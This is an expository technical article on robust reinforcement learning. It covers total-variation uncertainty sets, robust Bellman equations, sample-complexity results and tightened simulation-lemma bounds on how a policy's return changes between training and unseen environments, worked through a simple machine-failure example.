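# Transferring robustness from training to unseen environments in reinforcement learning: total-variation bounds on the evaluation gap

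## The problem: a guarantee on some environments, a test on others

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting in an environment. The agent receives a numerical reward for each action, and over many repetitions it adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to increase its total reward. Training mostly happens in simulators, where mistakes do little harm, but the policy is then used elsewhere, such as on a physical robot, in a hospital, or in a mobile-phone network. Sometimes a policy comes with a guarantee that its total reward stays above a certain level in every training environment. That guarantee does not cover the other environments in which people will use the policy.

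Standard evaluation assumes that the test environment has exactly the same dynamics as the training environment, as GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) point out in *CORE-RL*. Their motivating case is a telecoms operator that buys a policy for tilting antennas or setting transmission power, can only query it through an interface, and never learns which environment the vendor trained it in. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, built a sandbox to test tool-using language-model agents under controlled changes to their environment. The agents lost performance, to varying degrees, whether they had learned from worked examples or by reinforcement learning. Roboticists have long known this problem as the sim-to-real gap, and Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, complain that the language-model community treats it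 as new.

### Policies, kernels and returns

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process. The definitions below follow the tutorial by Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*. A Markov decision process has a set of states s, a set of actions a, a reward function r(s,a) with values between 0 and 1, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ below 1, and a transition kernel P(s'|s,a). The kernel gives the probability of each next state s' given the current state s and action a, regardless of how the agent reached s. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state.

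We use one small example throughout. A machine is either working or broken. While it works, it earns 1 per step, and after each step it breaks with probability p. Once broken, it stays broken and earns nothing. The only action is to run the machine, so p alone determines the transition kernel. The discount factor is 0.99.

The return J_P(π) of policy π in an environment with kernel P is the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. Since no reward exceeds 1, no return exceeds 1/(1−γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. The machine is still working at step t with probability (1−p)^t, so its return is the sum of γ^t(1−p)^t over all t, or

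J = 1 / (1 − γ(1−p)).

The value function V(s) is the return from starting state s, and J is the average of V(s) over the distribution of starting states. Here the machine starts in working order, so V equals J for the working machine, and V is 0 for the broken one.

The occupancy measure records where the policy spends its time. For each state-action pair,

d_P^π(s,a) = (1−γ) × the sum over t of γ^t × the probability of being in s and taking a at step t.

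The factor 1−γ makes the entries sum to 1. The return is then the average reward under d_P^π, divided by 1−γ. This measure depends on both the policy and the kernel, so the same policy visits different states in different environments. This will matter when the bounds have to weight some states more than others.

| Failure probability per step | Return | Discounted share of time spent working |
|---|---|---|
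| 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 50.25 | 0.5025 |
| 0.02 | 33.56 | 0.3356 |

A failure probability of one in a hundred per step halves the return, because a discount factor of 0.99 makes roughly the next hundred steps count. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) use a similar example in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, a corridor in which an agent must survive five steps without slipping. The agent succeeds with probability (1−p)^5, which is 0.951 at p = 0.01 and 0.904 at p = 0.02. Doubling the risk therefore lowers the corridor agent's success probability by about 5 per cent, but it lowers the machine's return by a third because the machine has to survive for longer.

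### How far apart two environments are

Total variation distance (TV) measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they give to each outcome. Suppose an agent calls a web service, and the call can succeed, time out or return incomplete data. These outcomes have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in the simulator, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in live use. The absolute differences are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, which sum to 0.4, so the distance is 0.2. The distance is also the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event, which here is the 0.2 difference in the probability that the call succeeds. It ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no outcome in common. Some papers leave out the half, which doubles every distance and changes the constants in their theorems.

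A kernel contains one distribution for every state-action pair, so comparing two kernels gives one distance per pair. These distances can be summarised by their maximum or by an average. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which compares a tabular clinical simulator with a perturbed copy of it, reports both and warns that small shifts at each step can build up over a trajectory into a real change in the states the policy visits.

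The machine is an example of this build-up. The distance between the kernels with failure probabilities p and q is |p − q| in the working state and 0 in the broken state. For p = 0.01 and q = 0.02, the largest distance is therefore 0.01, a hundredth of the maximum possible, but the returns differ by 16.69, about a sixth of the maximum possible.

### The two families, and what they share

The training family T is the set of environments on which the policy has a guarantee. The evaluation family E is the set on which it will be tested. All environments in both families have the same states, actions, rewards, discount factor and starting distribution. Only the transition kernel varies, so the terms "environment" and "kernel" are interchangeable here.

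These assumptions are common in the theory. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) studies a class of simulators that differ only in their transition probabilities, which depend on physical quantities such as mass and friction. In the drone example from *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024), the wind varies.

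These assumptions don't cover every mismatch between simulation and reality. Liu and colleagues sort such mismatches by whether they occur in the agent's observations, the effects of its actions, the transitions or the rewards. The transition kernel can often account for badly executed actions. If a motor sometimes slips, the same command leads to a different distribution over next states, and GS and colleagues model changed dynamics this way, by adding noise to the policy's actions. The rewards then stay the same across environments only if they depend on the state and the command, not on what the motor did. If a vendor trained the policy on a different reward from the one the client cares about, the assumptions fail, and no distance between kernels measures the difference. Changes in observations alone need separate treatment.

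The robust value of a policy over a family of environments is its lowest return in any of them. The machine's training family T contains every environment with failure probability p from 0 to 0.01, and its evaluation family E contains every one with p from 0 to 0.02. The return falls as p rises, so the worst environment in each family is the one with the highest p. The robust value is 50.25 over T and 33.56 over E.

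A certificate is a proved lower bound on the robust value over T. For the machine, the calculation is exact, so the certificate equals the robust value, 50.25. In realistic problems, the certificate is somewhat below the true robust value, and a certificate based on simulation runs holds only with a stated probability. The evaluation gap is the robust value over T minus the robust value over E, which for the machine is 50.25 − 33.56 = 16.69.

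Some published certificates for unseen environments cover less than they may seem to. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues guarantee, with confidence 1−δ, that the policy will reach performance level B on a new task with probability at least 1−ε. The new task must come from the same distribution as the tasks used to calculate the guarantee. If that distribution never produces a failure probability above 0.01, the guarantee does not cover a machine with a failure probability of 0.02.

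When a policy can be tested where it will be used, testing it there is often better than transferring a guarantee. GS and colleagues run the policy for many episodes at each noise level in a grid, count the failures and compute an upper limit on the true failure probability. But their evaluation environment is a simulator with added noise, so the result still has to be transferred to the live network. Transfer bounds are for that step, and for any case where trial runs are unavailable or too dangerous.

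### Three different questions about transfer

People who ask whether a policy "generalises" may mean any of three things, and a good answer to one can be a bad answer to another.

One question is whether the worst-case return carries over to the unseen environments. This is the question of robustness proper, and the evaluation gap above measures it. It requires only a list of the environments in each family, without probabilities over them. *Invariant Policy Learning* (Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues, 2021) takes this view for one-step decision problems such as choosing a drug dose. The learner sees some of the environments, and its score is its worst result over all of them, including the unseen ones. The drawback is that this approach leads to cautious policies. In the drone example, a policy that must cope with the strongest wind takes a long detour around the obstacles even on a calm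 day. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker therefore prefer to accept a small, stated risk of falling below the guaranteed level.

Another question is whether the average return carries over. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines the generalisation gap as average return on the training environments minus average return on the test environments. In Procgen, a widely used set of video games, the training environments are 200 fixed levels and the test draws on all levels. The average gap depends on how the environments are weighted. If every failure probability in each range is equally likely, the average return is 69.51 in training and 55.15 in evaluation, a gap of 14.36, which is slightly less than the worst-case gap. If the evaluation machines all have a failure probability of 0.02, the average gap is 35.95, more than twice the worst-case gap. So a bound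 on one gap is not automatically a bound on the other.

The remaining question is whether the policy is still close to the best one available. If the machine also had a slow setting that earned 0.4 per step and never broke it, that setting would return 40 in every environment. Full speed would have the better worst case on the training family, 50.25 against 40, but at a failure probability of 0.02 it would earn 6.44 less than the slow setting. The slow setting would have an evaluation gap of exactly zero, but on a machine that never fails it would earn 60 less than full speed. The survey makes the same point with a policy that acts at random, which will probably have no gap at all.

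Papers also differ on what counts as "the best available". Fickinger and colleagues compare the policy with the best policy for the real environment it ends up in. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the policy that does best on average over the environments, which is a milder standard. If the environments in the evaluation family are weighted equally, full speed beats the slow setting on average (55.15 against 40), so it meets the milder standard but fails the stricter one at 0.02.

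Total variation bounds by themselves apply to a given policy's returns and don't compare it with other policies. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026), on reinforcement learning for models that handle images as well as text, proves that a policy's mean reward changes by at most the range of the reward times the total variation distance between the training and test distributions. It also notes that this result does not limit how far the policy falls short of an optimal one. From here on, the main question is the worst case, with the average return considered alongside it, and the machine again has a single setting.

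### The form of a transfer bound

A bound that carries a certificate from T to E has the following form, for every environment Q in E:

return in Q ≥ certificate − penalty(distance from Q to the training family).

The penalty is zero when the distance is zero and grows with the distance. The main questions are how fast it grows and which distance to use.

A theorem in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) has this form, except that it starts from the return in one adversarial environment. The method trains a driving policy among simulated vehicles that learn to cause it trouble. Under the theorem, the policy's return in real traffic is at least its return among those vehicles, minus a penalty that grows with the divergence between the adversarial traffic and a reference model of ordinary traffic. The proof assumes that the reference model,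 which was fitted to driving logs, closely matches real traffic, so the penalty omits any difference between the logs and real traffic.

For the machine, the distance is 0.01 and the actual return is known. A valid penalty at that distance must be at least 16.69, because a smaller one would put the bound above the actual return. A penalty of 50.25 or more would lower the bound to 0 or below, making it useless because rewards are never negative.

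## How a worst-case guarantee is obtained on the training family

A transfer bound subtracts a penalty from a certificate, the worst-case guarantee on the training family, so we must prove the certificate first. For the machine, this took one line of algebra. When an environment has thousands of states and the family varies in more than one parameter, we can't find the worst environment by inspection. The standard tool is the robust Markov decision process, in which the training family is a ball of transition kernels around a central kernel and a recursive calculation finds the worst one.

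### The uncertainty set

The central kernel P₀ is the nominal kernel, usually that of the simulator. For a radius σ between 0 and 1, the total-variation uncertainty set contains every kernel P with

TV(P(·|s,a), P₀(·|s,a)) ≤ σ for every state s and every action a.

To find a policy's robust value over this set, imagine an adversary who knows the policy and picks the kernel that hurts it most.

If the nominal machine never breaks and σ = 0.01, the set allows any failure probability from 0 to 0.01 in the working state, as in the training family used so far. In the broken state, it also allows a repair with probability up to 0.01, although no machine in that family can be repaired. A repair can only raise the return, so the worst kernel still has p = 0.01 and no repairs, and the robust value is still 50.25.

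The definition limits each state-action pair separately, so the adversary's choice at one pair does not restrict its choice at any other. This assumption is called rectangularity. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) adopt it in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, as does most of this literature, because it makes the worst case computable. However, it can make the guarantee too pessimistic. Suppose the machine alternates between day and night shifts, and a fault gives it a failure probability of 0.01 on one kind of shift but never on both. Starting with a day shift, its lowest return is 66.67. Any rectangular set that contains both faults also contains a machine with both at once, which returns only 50.25. A certificate for the larger set is valid for the real family, since a minimum over more kernels cannot be higher, but it is at least 16.42 below the family's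 true worst case. A rectangular set for the drone is too pessimistic in the same way, because it lets the wind blow hard wherever the drone is.

Some models loosen the assumption by giving the adversary one budget per state to divide among the actions there. Lu, Chen and Si (2026) cover both versions in *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* and note that the best policy may have to randomise under the looser one. From here on, the sets are rectangular over state-action pairs.

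### The robust Bellman equation

With rectangularity, the worst case breaks up into one small problem per state-action pair. Write V(s) for the robust value of policy π from state s. It satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) × [ r(s,a) + γ × min Σ P(s') V(s') ],

where the inner sum runs over next states s' and the minimum over all distributions P within σ of P₀(·|s,a). With σ = 0 this is the ordinary Bellman equation, which says that a state is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the process goes next. To find the best robust policy instead of judging a given one, replace the average over actions by the maximum.

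Repeated substitution solves the equation. It starts with V = 0 everywhere, computes the right-hand side, and uses the result as the next V. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. With γ = 0.99, the error starts at 100 or less, and 917 rounds bring it below 0.01.

The inner minimum has a simple solution. Suppose an action can lead to three states, as follows, and σ = 0.2.

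| Next state | Robust value | Nominal probability | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 40 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Middling | 25 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Bad | 10 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The nominal average is 4 + 15 + 3 = 22. The adversary may move a total probability of 0.2, and it lowers the average most by moving probability from the best state to the worst. The best state has a probability of only 0.1, and moving all of it lowers the average by 0.1 × 30 = 3. The other 0.1 comes from the middle state and lowers the average by 0.1 × 15 = 1.5. The worst-case average is therefore 22 − 3 − 1.5 = 17.5.

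The same number comes out of a calculation that never mentions the worst-case distribution. Choose a ceiling α, cut every value above α down to α, take the nominal average, and subtract σ times the distance from α to the lowest value. The worst-case average is the largest result that any ceiling gives:

max over α of { E₀[min(V, α)] − σ(α − min V) },

where E₀ is the average under the nominal kernel and α lies between the lowest and highest values. In the example, a ceiling of 40 gives 22 − 6 = 16, and a ceiling of 25 gives 20.5 − 3 = 17.5, the maximum. This is the dual form. It replaces a search over whole distributions with a search over one number. It also needs only averages under the nominal kernel, so a learner can estimate it from simulator runs without ever sampling from the worst case.

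The term min V is the lowest value of any state, including states that P₀ never reaches from the current one. Earlier proofs of the dual form left out such states. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) include them in their proof in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*. The machine example needs this version because its nominal kernel never leads to the broken state. These sets can be pessimistic, since the adversary may send a robot that is one step from its goal to the bottom of a distant staircase, as long as the probability stays within σ. Wasserstein sets are one response, because they also account for the distance between states.

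### What it costs to learn a robust policy

So far P₀ was known. In practice a learner has to estimate it, and the cost is the number of samples needed. Shi and colleagues assume a simulator that the learner can set to any state-action pair and ask for a random next state. Their method draws the same number of samples at every pair, uses the observed frequencies as an estimate of P₀, and solves the robust Bellman equation around that estimate. With S states and A actions, the total number of samples that brings the policy's robust value within ε of the best possible is about

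SA / ( (1−γ)² × max{1−γ, σ} × ε² ),

leaving out constants and logarithms. They also prove that no method can do better than this, again up to constants and logarithms. Only a year earlier, Panaganti and Kalathil (2022), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, had needed S²A / ((1−γ)⁴ε²) samples, and could not tell whether the excess came from their proof or from the problem.

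Ordinary reinforcement learning needs about SA / ((1−γ)³ε²) samples. Learning a robust policy therefore never takes more samples than learning an ordinary one, even though the robust guarantee is stronger, and it takes fewer once σ exceeds 1−γ. This is because the adversary narrows the differences between the values of states.

Let M and m be the highest and lowest robust values of any state under some policy. From anywhere, the adversary can send the process to the worst state with probability σ and otherwise leave the nominal kernel alone. The best state is therefore worth at most 1 + γ(1−σ)M + γσm. Subtracting m from both sides, and using the fact that m is not negative, gives M − m ≤ 1 + γ(1−σ)(M − m), and hence

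M − m ≤ 1 / (1 − γ(1−σ)).

Shi and colleagues use a slightly looser form of this bound, 1/(γ max{1−γ, σ}). An error in the estimated kernel matters only to the extent that it moves probability between states with different values, so a rougher estimate is enough when the values are close together.

| Radius σ | Largest possible range of robust values | Samples needed, relative to σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
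| 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 50.25 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 9.17 | 1/10 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 1/50 |

The machine that nominally never breaks reaches the range in the middle column exactly, because its working state has that robust value and its broken state has 0. Whether robustness reduces the number of samples needed depends on how error is measured. At σ = 0.1, the learner needs a tenth as many samples as in the ordinary problem for the same absolute error ε, but an error of 1 is far more serious when the values span 9.17 than when they span 100. If the permitted error is instead a fixed percentage of the range, the same formula gives roughly ten times as many samples at σ = 0.1 as the ordinary problem needs.

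It also depends on giving the adversary the full radius at every state-action pair. In *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, Yang, Chen and Chi (2026) drop discounting and judge a policy by its long-run average reward per step. They let the radius vary between state-action pairs, up to σ. Their results have the bias span in place of 1/(1−γ). This span measures how much more total reward the best starting state brings than the worst before the long-run average takes over. Let H₀ be the span in the nominal problem and H_σ the span in the robust one. The learner needs about SA/ε² times the smaller of the two spans in samples. If ε is below about σH₀, it needs a further SA/ε² times σH_σ² samples. The upper and lower bounds match, so these extra samples for robustness are unavoidable.

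The two results are compatible. If the adversary has no power at some state-action pairs, it cannot bring all the values close together, and Yang and colleagues show that the span H_σ can then be arbitrarily large. If the radius is σ at every pair, Lu, Chen and Si prove that H_σ is at most 1/σ, so σH_σ² is at most H_σ and the extra amount stays modest.

Robust training is unnecessary if a worst-case loss of σH₀ in average reward is acceptable. Yang and colleagues prove that at least one policy that is optimal in the nominal environment loses at most this much. With σ = 0.001 and H₀ = 20, the bound is 0.02 per step.

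Measuring the distance between kernels in other ways has larger effects. For sets based on the χ² divergence, which heavily penalises changes to rare outcomes, Shi and colleagues find that a radius near 1 multiplies the ordinary sample requirement by about 1/(1−γ), here 100. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the number of samples needed depends on the smallest positive probability in the nominal kernel. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) narrows the gap between the upper and lower bounds on this number but does not close it everywhere. Kullback–Leibler sets have a more basic limitation for transfer, because they contain no kernel that reaches states the nominal kernel cannot. If the nominal machine never breaks, a set of any radius contains only machines that never break, so the certificate would be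 100 but would not cover any machine that can break.

All these counts apply to problems with a finite table of states and actions. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) caution in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that sharp results exist only for relatively basic settings. Steering a robot from camera images with a neural network is well outside those settings.

### When the learner can only act

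A simulator that can start from any state is a strong assumption. More often, the agent must begin each episode, or run, from a fixed start and observe only the states its actions lead to. Lu, Zhong and colleagues show that robust learning can then be impossible, no matter how long the agent trains.

The counterexample resembles the machine. It has a good state that earns 1 per step and a bad state that earns nothing, and each episode lasts three steps. In the training environment, the good state always leads back to itself. The bad state offers two actions, one more likely than the other to lead back to the good state. The agent starts in the good state, so during training it never visits the bad one and never learns which action is better. The adversary, however, can send it to the bad state with probability σ.

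Suppose σ = 0.1 and the two actions succeed with nominal probabilities 0.9 and 0.2. An agent that chooses the wrong action loses 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 per episode in the worst case. An agent that chooses between them with equal probability loses half of that on average, and a million training episodes will not improve its odds. A training environment that reaches the bad state very rarely doesn't help much either. If the probability of reaching it shrinks exponentially with the length of the episode, the number of episodes needed grows exponentially.

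In *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) measure how difficult learning is by the supremal visitation ratio, which is how much more often the agent may visit a state under the shifted dynamics than under the training dynamics. They show that the number of episodes must grow with this ratio, and that learning can become exponentially hard if the ratio is unbounded.

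The difficulty disappears when the lowest robust value across all states is zero, as Lu, Zhong and colleagues assume. This holds, for example, if the agent earns nothing in some state and cannot leave it, as with the broken machine. The agent then has nothing to learn about how to behave in that state, and they give an algorithm that learns efficiently by interaction alone.

Certifying a policy is easier than finding the best one. If rewards are never negative, an evaluator can assign the value 0 to every state that the training runs never reached and use those values in the dual form. The resulting lower bound is valid, but it may be far too low.

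### Certificates and weaker claims

A result like that of Shi and colleagues guarantees that the learned policy is close to the best robust policy, but it does not give a number for the certificate. That number can be calculated by finding the policy's robust value around the estimated kernel and subtracting an allowance for sampling error. Yang and colleagues do this for several candidate policies, computing a lower confidence bound on each one's robust average reward and returning the policy with the highest bound. With high probability, all the bounds hold at once.

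People also call a policy robust when it has done well in every environment on a test list. Even if every test is exact, the lowest return on the list is only an upper bound on the robust value, because the worst environment may not be on the list. A certificate is a lower bound. Testing the machine at failure probabilities 0, 0.002, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.008 gives a minimum of 55.80, but the robust value over the training family is 50.25. A finer grid fixes this for one parameter, but combinations are harder to cover. If the day fault and the night fault can occur together, testing each separately gives 66.67 and 67.00 and misses the return of 50.25 when both are present. A transfer bound that starts from a tested minimum can therefore fail even on the training family.

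Domain randomisation supports a still weaker claim, because it trains a policy on simulators whose physical quantities, such as friction or mass, vary at random, and maximises the *average* return over them. At full speed, the machine's equally weighted average return over its training family was 69.51, and its worst was 50.25. Suppose the slow setting were available again and earned 0.6 per step, a return of 60 in every environment. Randomised training would choose full speed for its higher average, while worst-case training would choose the slow setting for its higher minimum.

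How much a policy can lose this way depends on the problem. Panaganti and Kalathil prove that a policy optimised only for the nominal environment can do as badly in the worst case as one that acts at random. Randomised training uses more environments and often helps in practice, but a high average return does not by itself give a useful lower bound on the return in the least favourable simulator.

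### Inside the set there is no gap

If an evaluation kernel Q lies within σ of P₀ at every state-action pair, then Q is in the uncertainty set. If the certificate is a minimum over that whole set, the policy's return in Q is at least the certificate, with no penalty. An average distance below σ is not enough, because a single pair beyond σ puts Q outside the set.

One way to handle a new environment is therefore to enlarge the set until it contains that environment. When the set is centered on the machine that never breaks, a radius of 0.02 covers every evaluation environment, but the certificate drops from 50.25 to 33.56. Enlarging the set also means recomputing the worst case, which requires the nominal kernel or the ability to sample from it. A client who has only the policy and a certificate for σ = 0.01 needs a bound on how much return the policy can lose between a kernel inside the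 set and one outside it.

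## One policy in two environments: from kernel distance to difference in return

Take a kernel P inside the certified set and a kernel Q outside it, and run the same policy π in both environments. Suppose the two kernels are never more than δ apart:

TV(P(·|s,a), Q(·|s,a)) ≤ δ for every state s and every action a.

The standard bound on the difference in return is the simulation lemma:

|J_P(π) − J_Q(π)| ≤ γδ / (1−γ)².

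Kearns and Singh (2002) proved the first version of this bound in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. They were designing an agent that builds a model of an unknown environment from its own experience, and they needed to know how accurate the model had to be before the agent could plan with it. In transfer, P corresponds to the model and Q to the real environment.

### The proof through the Bellman equation

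Let V be any function of the state, with highest value M and lowest value m. In a single step, replacing P(·|s,a) with Q(·|s,a) moves at most δ of probability, in the worst case all from a state where V is M to one where V is m. The average of V over next states therefore changes by at most δ(M − m). In the earlier three-state example, this limit is 0.2 × 30 = 6, compared with the actual fall of 4.5.

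Now write the Bellman equation for the policy's value function in each environment, V_P and V_Q, and subtract one from the other. The immediate rewards cancel. For each action, what remains is γ times

Σ P(s'|s,a) V_P(s') − Σ Q(s'|s,a) V_Q(s')
= Σ [P(s'|s,a) − Q(s'|s,a)] V_P(s') + Σ Q(s'|s,a) [V_P(s') − V_Q(s')].

The sum containing P − Q is the effect of making one transition under the wrong kernel and carrying on in P afterwards. Values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so this sum is at most δ/(1−γ). The sum containing V_P − V_Q is an average of differences in value, so it cannot exceed D, the largest difference in value at any state. Hence

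D ≤ γδ/(1−γ) + γD, and so D ≤ γδ/(1−γ)².

The returns average these values over the same starting distribution, so they also differ by at most D.

One factor of 1/(1−γ) is the largest loss a single misdirected transition can cause, since it can move the process from a state with value 1/(1−γ) to one with value 0. The other factor comes from solving for D and reflects the discounted number of steps at which this can happen. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.001, the expected loss per transition is at most 0.001 × 100 = 0.1. The discounted number of transitions is 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 99, so the total loss is at most 9.9. The γ in the numerator appears because the first reward arrives before any transition.

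An evaluator who knows the policy's values in P can use their actual range in place of 1/(1−γ). If the machine breaks with probability 0.10 per step in P, its working state has value 9.17. For δ = 0.01, the bound then falls from 99 to 9.08.

### Why published constants differ by a factor of 2

Some of the disagreement is only in notation. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) gives the bound as γεV_max/(2(1−γ)), where V_max is the largest possible value and ε is the largest L1 distance between the kernels (the sum of absolute differences, without the factor of 1/2 in total variation). Since ε = 2δ and V_max = 1/(1−γ) here, this equals the bound above.

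In other papers the extra 2 makes the bound weaker. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) measures the distance in total variation, with rewards between 0 and 1, but multiplies it by 2γ/(1−γ)². This constant results from multiplying the L1 distance by the largest value instead of the total variation distance by the range of values. In the three-state example, the L1 distance is 0.4 and the largest value is 40, which gives 16, while the correct limit is 6.

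Both next-state distributions sum to 1, so subtracting a constant from every value leaves the difference between the two averages unchanged. Subtracting the midpoint, 1/(2(1−γ)), halves the largest absolute value and removes the factor of 2 from the bound. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) likewise state in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* that the two averages differ by at most half the range times the L1 distance. If rewards ran from −1 to 1, the range of values would be 2/(1−γ), and the bound would need the factor of 2.

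In Dann and colleagues' version, a factor of 1/(1−γ) is included in the average, so it isn't written separately. They average the distance over the states the policy visits, using an occupancy measure that sums to 1/(1−γ) instead of 1.

Kearns and Singh's original lemma also used a different condition, requiring each transition probability to be accurate to within some α. These small errors add up: with 1,000 possible next states, an error of 0.001 in every probability can produce a total variation distance of 0.5. Kearns and Singh therefore needed α to be of order (ε/(N·T·G))² to keep the difference in return to at most ε, where N is the number of states, T the number of steps that matter and G the largest possible total reward over those steps. The square comes from their proof. They set aside all paths that include a very unlikely transition, because a small absolute error there can be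 a large relative one, and compared the probabilities of the remaining paths factor by factor.

A condition that depends on the number of states, N, cannot be used for a robot whose position varies continuously. Kakade, Kearns and Langford (2003), in *Exploration in Metric State Spaces*, replaced it with a limit α, independent of N, on the L1 distance between whole next-state distributions. Under their lemma, a policy's average reward over T steps differs between the two environments by at most α(T+1), where the extra α allows for errors in the rewards.

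### How much probability the two environments still share

With γ = 0.99, the classical bound reaches 100, the largest possible difference in return, at δ = 0.0101. For larger δ, the bound still holds but is uninformative.

The cause is easier to see from the distributions over states. Let p_t and q_t be the distributions of the state after t steps in P and in Q. The two returns differ only because these distributions do, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, so

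|J_P(π) − J_Q(π)| ≤ Σ γ^t × TV(p_t, q_t), summed over all steps t.

If each step adds at most δ to the distance, then TV(p_t, q_t) ≤ tδ. The sum of tγ^t is γ/(1−γ)², which gives the classical bound again. But with δ = 0.01, the bound tδ reaches 2 after 200 steps, and a total variation distance can never exceed 1. The classical proof overcounts because it adds the full δ at every step, even when some of the probability has already diverged.

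Bounds in which error accumulates linearly in this way are still common. For games in which several players act at once, *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) bounds the L1 distance between state distributions after h steps by h times the largest one-step error.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, follow the probability that the two distributions still have in common. The overlap after t steps is

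Σ min(p_t(s), q_t(s)) = 1 − TV(p_t, q_t), summed over states s.

For the web service described earlier, the smaller of the two probabilities is 0.5 for success, 0.2 for a time-out and 0.1 for incomplete data. These sum to 0.8, which is 1 minus the distance of 0.2.

At the start, the overlap is 1. Consider the probability that both environments have in state s after t steps, and follow it for one more step. Write P_π(s'|s) and Q_π(s'|s) for the transition probabilities once the policy has chosen its action. Averaging over actions cannot push the kernels further apart, so these are still within δ of each other. At least 1−δ of the shared probability therefore arrives at the same next states in both environments:

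Σ min(p_{t+1}(s'), q_{t+1}(s')) ≥ Σ min(p_t(s), q_t(s)) × Σ min(P_π(s'|s), Q_π(s'|s)) ≥ (1−δ) × Σ min(p_t(s), q_t(s)).

Probability that has separated may come together again, but that only increases the overlap, so the overlap after t steps is at least (1−δ)^t.

The same number can be derived by considering two copies of the agent, one running in P and the other in Q. If two distributions are a distance d apart, one can draw from both at once so that the draws disagree with probability exactly d. The two copies' next states are drawn this way. As long as the copies are in the same state and take the same action, they separate with probability at most δ per step, so they are still together after t steps with probability at least (1−δ)^t. *REBA* (2026), on planning for agents that cannot observe the full state, uses this construction but gets the linear limit again because it adds the probabilities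 of separating instead of multiplying the probabilities of staying together.

The rest is a geometric series. At worst, the probability that has separated earns 1 per step in one environment and 0 in the other, while the shared probability earns the same in both. The difference in return is therefore at most

Σ γ^t × [1 − (1−δ)^t] = 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−δ)) = γδ / ((1−γ)(1−γ+γδ)).

| Kernel distance δ | Classical bound | Lobel and Parr's bound | Overlap after 100 steps, at least |
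|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 | 0.905 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 | 0.366 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 | 0.00003 |

All the rows use γ = 0.99, so no true difference can exceed 100. Lobel and Parr's bound approaches that limit as δ grows but never exceeds it. Both bounds are smaller when the horizon is shorter. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, they are 0.90 and 0.83, and the largest possible difference is 10.

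Strehl and Littman (2005) stated an equivalent formula in *A Theoretical Analysis of Model-Based Interval Estimation*, before the formula was proved optimal. They gave no proof there and used it as a step towards what they called a slight improvement on Kearns and Singh. Both versions also cover rewards that differ between the environments by at most ε_R, in which case the numerator γδ becomes γδ + (1−γ)ε_R.

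### The pair of environments that attains the bound

Lobel and Parr show that no smaller bound in terms of δ and γ can hold for every pair of environments. Their two-state example is the machine with failure probability 0 in P and δ in Q.

The machine's returns are 1/(1−γ) and 1/(1−γ(1−δ)), and their difference equals the bound. For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the returns are 100 and 50.25, a difference of 49.75. Every inequality in the proof holds with equality here because the machine loses a fraction δ of the remaining shared probability at each step, never recovers any of it, and earns 0 instead of 1 on the lost part.

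Discounting by γ has the same effect on the expected return as ending the process with probability 1−γ after each step. In Q, a breakdown can also end the process, so the effective discount factor is γ(1−δ), which is 0.9801 here. This shortens the horizon from 100 steps to 50.25.

That shorter horizon appeared earlier as the largest possible range of robust values when the adversary has radius δ at every state-action pair, and it leads to a second derivation of the bound. Let Q be the worst kernel within δ of P for this policy. The Bellman proof works equally well if the loss from a misdirected transition is measured with V_Q instead of V_P, and the values in V_Q span at most 1/(1−γ+γδ). Substituting this range for the 1/(1−γ) in the one-step loss turns the classical bound into Lobel and Parr's. Every other kernel within δ of P gives a return at least as high, so the same bound applies to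 its loss. Exchanging P and Q gives the same bound for gains.

### Where the classical bound is good enough

If x = γδ/(1−γ) is the kernel distance δ multiplied by the discounted number of transitions, the classical bound is x/(1−γ) and Lobel and Parr's is x/((1+x)(1−γ)). The classical bound is therefore too high by a factor of 1 + x. At γ = 0.99, this factor is about 1.1 for δ = 0.001, 2 for δ = 0.01 and 10.9 for δ = 0.1.

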